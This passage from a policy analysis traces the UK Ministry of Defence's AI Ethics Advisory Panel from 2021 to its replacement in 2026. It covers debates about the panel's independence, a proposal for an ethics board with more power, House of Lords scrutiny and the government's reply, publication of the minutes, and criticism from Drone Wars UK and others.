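In October 2021, members discussed whether an independent board or body could strengthen oversight by checking that projects followed the principles. The minutes do not record an answer.

In July 2022, members discussed what the panel should become now that the policy was public. They broadly agreed that it should remain a "community of expertise", which they thought protected their independence and allowed flexible, open discussion. They also noted that if the panel had formal policy-making powers, they would have to declare interests in companies they had ties to.

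That last reason is odd, because the terms of reference already required such declarations. The MOD does not seem to have enforced the rule consistently. In May 2024, more than three years after the panel first met, the DAU was still planning to contact members to compile their conflicts of interest.

The argument from independence is stronger, because a member who approves a policy shares responsibility for it and may find it harder to criticise later. Peter Lee made a related point in April 2023, when he said that members should not be held accountable for the department's actions. He wanted any annual report from the panel to include dissenting voices, which would make it less uniform but more credible. The chair, Parmenter, agreed that the panel should be an "independent, critical friend". This kind of independence leaves members free to object, but it gives officials no reason to wait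 for their agreement.

Taddeo proposed a different arrangement at the same meeting, in a presentation that the MOD almost entirely blacked out. Moore-Bick later described it as a method for an ethics board with "greater decision-making powers than this panel currently has". The published version is almost certainly *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024), although the minutes do not give a title. Dstl funded the research, and the paper applies its method to the MOD's principles and includes the "tolerance thresholds" that Moore-Bick mentioned. Blanchard, its second author, addressed the panel in December 2025.

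Taddeo and colleagues start from the problem that ethical principles, like constitutional ones, are too general to settle particular cases. If an institution leaves the interpretation to its employees, they may lack the expertise or choose whichever reading is most convenient. The paper gives the task to a board independent of the institution, with experts and representatives of the armed forces, civil society, humanitarian organisations and technology companies. The board works in three steps:

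1. It divides the life of an AI system into stages, from procurement to retirement, and identifies the ethical risks and the people accountable at each stage.
2. It asks what each principle is meant to protect and turns the answer into requirements. The institution should treat these as necessary conditions for moving to the next stage.
3. It decides which principle should prevail when two conflict in a given context, and how strictly a project must meet each requirement.

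Before design work began on its hypothetical targeting software, the Army might have to present an ethical risk analysis with effective safeguards, evidence that the military benefit justified any harm to rights, and proof that the supplier was open about its product. The board would tolerate very little missing information from the supplier, because an error could kill someone, but it could be more lenient with software for managing spare parts. To limit the workload, the board could set standard requirements for low-risk systems and examine only the riskier ones individually.

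The board's main power would be to set conditions, and the institution could also ask it to rule on whether a project had met them. This is narrower than the general veto over military operations that Taddeo, speaking to a House of Lords inquiry, also wanted some body to have. Taddeo and colleagues leave enforcement to the institution and concede that guidelines would achieve little without it. Their proposal still answers the consensus among members in 2022, who feared that power would compromise their independence, by treating independence as the reason to trust a board with power.

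Moore-Bick told the panel in January 2024 that the paper set out "a useful vision" and that the MOD was considering its lessons. He then presented three options: a possible transparency report, more case studies, and opportunities for members to advise on the work of the Defence AI Centre. Members agreed that these would be useful, but none of the options would have given the panel a say in decisions. JSP 936, which the MOD issued internally by May, left approval with officials and ministers. A board with decision-making powers does not appear again in the minutes of the four later meetings.

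## What Parliament, information requests and the press found

Until the summer of 2023, outsiders knew little about the panel beyond its purpose, its members and the three meetings it had held by June 2022. More emerged when a House of Lords committee questioned one of the members and later the chair, and when Drone Wars UK obtained the panel's papers under the Freedom of Information Act.

### A member's evidence to the Lords

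The House of Lords set up its AI in Weapon Systems Committee in January 2023. According to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023), the committee heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions. Taddeo gave evidence that spring, and Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, asked about the panel during the session.

His questions, which Drone Wars UK quotes at length in *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee*, were mostly about the panel's members. He wanted to know how people qualified for a seat, whether the MOD had asked Taddeo about her interests, and whether it had paid for research by any of the academics. He also complained that he could not find out how often the panel had met or what it had advised.

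Taddeo replied that these were very good questions, "which the MoD should address". She agreed that the panel's processes and records could be more transparent, and said this came up whenever the members met. She said each discussion lasted about an hour and a half, too short to "even scratch the surface" of many issues, and that members had so far only received drafts and commented on them. She thought the panel was a good effort but hoped nobody would consider it sufficient to ensure ethical behaviour in defence.

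Her account is credible because she had attended every meeting and was speaking publicly about a body she still belonged to. It also fits the early minutes, which show that officials' drafts took up much of the meetings. She had an alternative to promote, as she was developing a proposal for a board with more power, but her complaints about time and records do not depend on it.

### The papers released in August 2023

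Drone Wars UK published the terms of reference and the records of the first five meetings in August 2023. The MOD had refused to publish them.

Drone Wars UK's main criticism was that the MOD was taking far too long to turn its principles into working rules. Thirty months after the panel's first meeting, those rules still did not exist. The group blamed the department rather than the panel's members, who it thought had "a keen appetite for their work". It argued that the MOD could hardly claim to set an example in governing AI while projects went ahead without an ethical framework.

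The charge was correct about the dates. The MOD published JSP 936, which supplied the rules, in November 2024, about two years and five months after the principles, although parts of defence were already applying it by May 2024. The released papers contain no evidence that any project breached a principle in the meantime, but they were unlikely to, because the panel had not yet examined any of the MOD's projects.

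The MOD's general answer was that rules had always applied to AI. Lincoln told the Lords committee a few weeks later that the department's approach to AI was not new, although the technology was. New weapons already had to pass safety reviews, trials and a legal review. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who had proposed the inquiry, could not see how this was consistent with the department's emphasis on special ethical principles for AI. James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, conceded that AI in weapons did raise specific issues, and Lincoln then said that the principles had been written to address AI's risks. Cartlidge's concession makes the delay harder to excuse, because if existing procedures did not cover everything, teams had no settled method for dealing with the rest until JSP 936 was published.

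### What the MOD told the committee

The Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), from its hearing on 7 September 2023, shows how little the department volunteered about the panel. Lincoln introduced himself as the official with overall responsibility to ministers for implementing the defence AI strategy. He did not mention then that he also chaired the panel. The committee heard this from the minister, Cartlidge, well into the session. Cartlidge called it "our own AI ethics panel" and said it was "very handy" that its chairman was sitting beside him. The third witness, Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes of Strategic Command, had joined the panel by January 2024.

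The Bishop of Coventry asked whether the MOD had any way of testing whether its principles reached operational practice. Lincoln pointed to JSP 936, which the department was still writing. The bishop then asked whether the panel, or a body like it, could help judge whether the whole system was coherent. Lincoln replied, "I am sure we can reflect on that."

Clement-Jones asked how often the panel met, who belonged to it and how issues came before it. Lincoln said that it had met five times, would meet again in a week and included critics of government policy, but he did not explain how issues came before it. Lord Lisvane, chair of the Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, asked for written details of the panel's work programme, meetings and membership, and Cartlidge agreed to provide them. The committee's list of publications includes an annex to a letter from Cartlidge to Lisvane.

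Clement-Jones also asked how the MOD knew what the public would accept. Cartlidge pointed to elections, published strategies and hearings like this one. The government later replied in writing that defence did not usually consult or poll the public at large, but made significant efforts to understand different perspectives on autonomous weapons, "including through forums such as the Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel". The panel was unsuited to gauging public opinion because its outside members were specialists whom the MOD had picked, and for most of the period they could not tell the public what they had discussed.

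### The committee's recommendations and the government's reply

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. It found that the MOD's aspiration to be responsible in its use of AI "has not lived up to reality". The government had said that transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but the committee wrote that it had "not found this yet to be the case". The committee recommended that the government publish the panel's papers and an annual transparency report, and that it immediately widen the panel's remit to cover the use of the principles in armed conflict and the ethics of AI in autonomous weapons.

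In the Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (February 2024), the government accepted that it had "more to do" and said it was already reviewing the panel's role.

| The committee asked for | The government's answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of reference and membership | Publication "shortly" | Both are on GOV.UK |
| Minutes | Publication of the six existing sets "shortly" | All eleven sets are public |
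| Agendas | No specific answer | The minutes list the items discussed |
| Annual transparency report | Officials were examining options for regular reporting | No sign of a report |
| Wider remit | The terms already covered both subjects | AI in targeting reached the agenda in December 2025 |

The last answer is formally correct, since the terms cover the "full span" of principles and policies on ethical AI in defence and do not exclude weapons or war. But the committee was complaining about what the panel actually worked on, and the MOD itself had written in 2022 that the panel took no part in making its policy on lethal autonomous weapons. The government agreed with the recommendation but said it had already been met, and so avoided any duty to bring such weapons to the panel for discussion. Almost two years passed before an agenda item dealt with AI and targeting.

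The government also said it was examining how far "an independent expert function" could consider sensitive military uses of AI. This was the most promising part of the reply, since a group that sees only policies and volunteered examples cannot say much about the systems most likely to cause harm. But the government committed only to looking at options, and the three options Moore-Bick had put to members the month before did not include a review of sensitive projects.

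The reply said that the panel had met six times, most recently in September 2023, but a seventh meeting had already taken place on 25 January. It also called the panel "instrumental" in developing the ethical principles, which is more than the minutes support.

The government was firmer on matters that could have limited its choice of weapons. It refused to adopt the committee's definitions of autonomous weapons, arguing that campaigners for a ban would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* said the reply failed to engage with other ethical perspectives and merely confirmed a course already chosen. Drone Wars UK observed in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) that the committee's members all came from the political and security establishment, and that their conclusions were "hardly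 radical". Criticism of the panel's secrecy therefore did not come only from opponents of military AI.

The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, one speaker welcomed the review of the panel's role and transparency. The Earl of Minto, replying for the MOD, said the government agreed with the advice to proceed with caution (*Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024).

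### The minutes become public

Under the original terms, the minutes were private. At the sixth meeting, on 15 September 2023, the MOD agreed to publish the minutes of future meetings. This was eight days after Lincoln's appearance before the Lords and a few weeks after Drone Wars UK had put the earlier records online. The February 2024 reply extended the promise to all previous meetings, and the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) show that the MOD had published those minutes by then.

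The timing suggests that outside pressure did much to change the rule. Members had been asking for more openness since at least October 2021, at every meeting by Taddeo's account, but the rule changed only when a parliamentary committee and a campaign group were also asking. No document gives the MOD's reasons, so the members' repeated requests may have contributed too.

Drone Wars UK had already published the terms of reference and the records of the first five meetings, so the minutes of the sixth were the main new document among those the department promised in February. The change mattered more for later meetings, because anyone could then follow the panel's business without making a request and waiting for officials to decide what to release.

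### Interests and the annual report

The MOD had also promised to publish members' declarations of interest. The panel had been meeting for two years when Browne asked about interests in 2023, and in May 2024 the DAU was still planning to collect the declarations. There is no sign that it published them afterwards. The MOD describes its GOV.UK page as containing terms of reference, membership and minutes, and does not mention interests.

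Published sources give some of the information. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel members list* (2024) gives Colosimo's employer as BAE Systems. The minutes describe Taddeo as an ethics fellow of Dstl at the Alan Turing Institute, and Drone Wars UK reported that she received research funding from Dstl. Whetham's team had the Dstl contract for the training tool. The answer to Browne's question about academics is therefore yes for at least two of them. The published papers do not show how much money was involved or whether other members had similar arrangements.

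Such funding is common among academics who study military ethics, and a rule against it would exclude many experts. It did not stop Taddeo from criticising the panel in Parliament. Declarations are meant to let readers judge for themselves, for example when a member comments on a policy that would create demand for an employer's products.

The annual transparency report also seems never to have been published. Members had discussed an annual report in April 2023, months before the Lords recommended one, and Moore-Bick listed a possible transparency report among his options in January 2024. GOV.UK's description of the panel's documents does not include one. In 2025 the MOD published *Laying the Groundwork*, which includes some of what a transparency report might have contained, but it describes the work of MOD organisations on responsible AI and not the advice they received from the panel.

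### Was the panel independent?

The MOD did not always call the panel independent. The 2022 policy statement applied the word only to a different committee, and in 2023 Cartlidge called the panel "our own". But in February 2024, the government responded to a charge of insufficient transparency and challenge by citing the creation of "an independent expert panel" as evidence of its openness.

The panel's arrangements are evidence against that description. An MOD official chaired every meeting, the MOD's policy team wrote the papers and the minutes, and members served by invitation. By 2024, six of the fifteen people on the list worked for the department. The panel could not publish its own views, so Parliament and the public learned them from the MOD or from individual members. Drone Wars UK added that, because the panel only advised, the people responsible for winning battles would make the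 final decisions on ethics.

The members' conduct counts in the panel's favour. They said in meetings that policy lagged behind practice and that the work lacked direction, and the secretariat recorded these criticisms. Taddeo criticised the panel before a parliamentary committee and continued to attend for more than two years. The MOD also kept Moyes, who ran a campaigning organisation, on the list of members. It could have let either membership lapse without breaking any rule, which suggests that it wanted more than agreement.

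Some outside members nevertheless had long-standing connections with defence, which are harder to assess than a contract. Cartlidge told the Lords that Peter Lee had been an RAF chaplain from 2001 to 2008. Such a background may make a person more sympathetic to the armed forces, but it also brings knowledge of how they work. Lee insisted in April 2023 that the panel should not have to answer for the department's actions, and he wanted any annual report to include dissent.

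If, as he says, members do not answer for what the MOD does, the MOD should not use their presence as a sign that they approve of it. The February 2024 reply came close to doing so. It cited the panel's existence and its part in the principles as proof of good practice but did not report any objections members had made. An annual report of the kind Lee wanted would have let readers compare the MOD's claim with those objections.

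The outside members were more independent than the panel itself. Most of them had careers that did not depend on the MOD's approval, and they used that freedom to disagree. But the department controlled when they met, what they discussed and, until 2023, whether anyone else heard about it. The MOD could have changed much of this by appointing an outside chair or letting members publish a short statement each year, without giving the panel any power over decisions.

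### The replacement in 2026

According to Drone Wars UK, the MOD had replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group by the autumn of 2026. Its article does not give a date for the change, a reason from the department or the new body's remit. In August 2026 the panel's page on GOV.UK still described it in the present tense and mentioned no successor. The replacement happened after the meeting of 3 December 2025, when officials told members that they did not yet know who would chair the panel in the reorganised department.

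That reorganisation is one possible cause. The old panel depended on the Second Permanent Secretary, and once responsibilities moved, the MOD may have found it simpler to start again than to rewrite the terms. Drone Wars UK suspected a change of priorities, and remarked that the department apparently preferred experts to ethics. The new name offers some support for this because it drops "ethics", although "expert" was already in use: the file containing the original terms of reference called the body an "AI Ethics Expert Advisory Panel". Still, a group with a broader title could consider ethics alongside safety and engineering, and might see more of the department's work as a result. Settling the question would require the new group's terms of reference and membership.

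Drone Wars UK pointed out that the MOD had at the same time given £100 million to Taskforce RAID, a unit for rapid AI development, and that ministers had exempted the unit from standard financial and procedural controls. In October, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new government had "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI. Later that month, the campaign group Action on Armed Violence published *Britain's military AI revolution*, in which its director, Overton (2026), named secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards as threats to human control.

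On 13 November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that the new group had not yet met. Its story was about the Digital Targeting Web, a planned network that would use AI to combine information from across the armed forces, rank targets and match them to weapons. POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, says the first parts of the network were due in 2026.

If the Bureau was right, more than eleven months had passed since the last recorded meeting of either body, longer than any gap between the old panel's meetings. That meeting had covered AI in targeting. On the day of the Bureau's report, Overton (2026) raised concerns in *Autonomous military targeting* about human control and civilian casualties in the UK's plans, and criticised the MOD for failing to record civilian harm. An advisory group that was meeting could have put the same concerns to officials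 while the network was still under development.
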